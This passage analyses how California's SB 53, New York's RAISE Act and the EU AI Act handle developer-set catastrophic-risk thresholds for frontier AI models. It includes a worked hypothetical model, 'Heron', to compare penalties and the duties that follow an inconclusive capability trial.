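California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed on 29 September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU level. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to CalMatters, these developers must write, implement and publish a framework for their most advanced models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the framework must state how the developer "defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk". The law lists the dangers, including expert-level help with biological weapons and a model evading its developer's control. But the developer decides what level of capability is too high and what to do if it can't tell whether a model has reached it.

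The duty to implement the framework gives these choices legal force. A developer that breaks a promise to apply safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. SB 53 as enacted also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that followed its framework, reported honestly and still failed to detect that a model had crossed a threshold would probably not have broken the law.

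New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026, closely tracks California's law with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* confirms that both laws require developers to explain their own approach to catastrophic risk thresholds. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. They are now $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

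New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Unlike California, New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that this office will be able to make rules. That could become important, because the office might require more precise thresholds if its authority extends that far.

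Both state laws rely mainly on disclosure, so of the four approaches they are closest to regular risk reports. The states can also enforce any of the other three if a developer has written it into its framework. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a strict default creates much more legal risk than a vague one. Anthropic replaced its automatic duties with risk reports in February 2026, the month after SB 53 took effect. Its stated reasons were unrelated to the law, but the change left California with less to enforce.

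Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that SB 53 is narrower than earlier proposals, which would have required third-party audits. Without an audit, the state has little independent evidence of whether a developer assessed its model correctly. Zhang sees one advantage over the EU in that California's law indirectly covers unreleased models by requiring assessments of the risks from internal use.

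### One uncertain model under three laws

Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that its developer has enough revenue for the state laws to apply in full. The developer's own threshold is a 30% success rate among assisted novices. In its trial, 24% succeeded, with an interval from 13% to 40%.

| | EU AI Act and code | California | New York, from January 2027 |
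|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same as California |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The developer, which must justify it to the AI Office | The developer | The developer |
| Duty after an inconclusive trial | Do not proceed until the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Whatever the developer's framework requires | Whatever the developer's framework requires |
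| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Heron's compute is 30 times the level that triggers the EU's presumption, so the developer has extra duties whatever the trial shows. If it has signed the code, it must also choose a safety margin. Suppose that later testers have typically found success rates 1.2 times as high as the developer's own. Multiplying the top of the interval by 1.2 gives 48%, far above the threshold, so the developer has to add safeguards and reassess the risk before release. Heron would still be over the threshold with the larger trial of 250 novices, because the margin raises that trial's upper limit from 29% to about 35%.

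If the developer applied the same margin to its central estimate, it would get 28.8% and could declare Heron below the threshold. The code doesn't specify which figure to use. The AI Office could object that this calculation leaves out the uncertainty from testing only 25 people, and the code's requirement to consider the limits of an assessment would support that objection. If the developer disagreed, it would have to defend its calculation to the AI Office, which can restrict the model.

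In California, the outcome depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised safeguards unless it could rule out that Heron had crossed the threshold, leaving them out would break the law, even if Heron's true rate were 20%. A developer that promised safeguards only after a proven crossing could release Heron without them and still follow its own framework, even if the true rate were 35%. New York would probably treat both developers the same way, unless its new office makes stricter rules.

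The penalties also affect how much a developer would lose by ignoring its own framework. In the earlier example, safeguards cost $100 million, so a single maximum penalty in California would be 1% of what the developer saved by leaving them out. Damage to its reputation might deter the developer more. The largest possible EU fine could easily exceed the cost of the safeguards.

If the Commission repeated the Heron trial with 25 new novices, it would probably get an interval just as wide. It could still act without establishing the true rate, by showing that the developer had not adequately justified the release. In California, an interval from 13% to 40% would not be enough, because the state would have to show that the developer had broken its own framework or misled the public.
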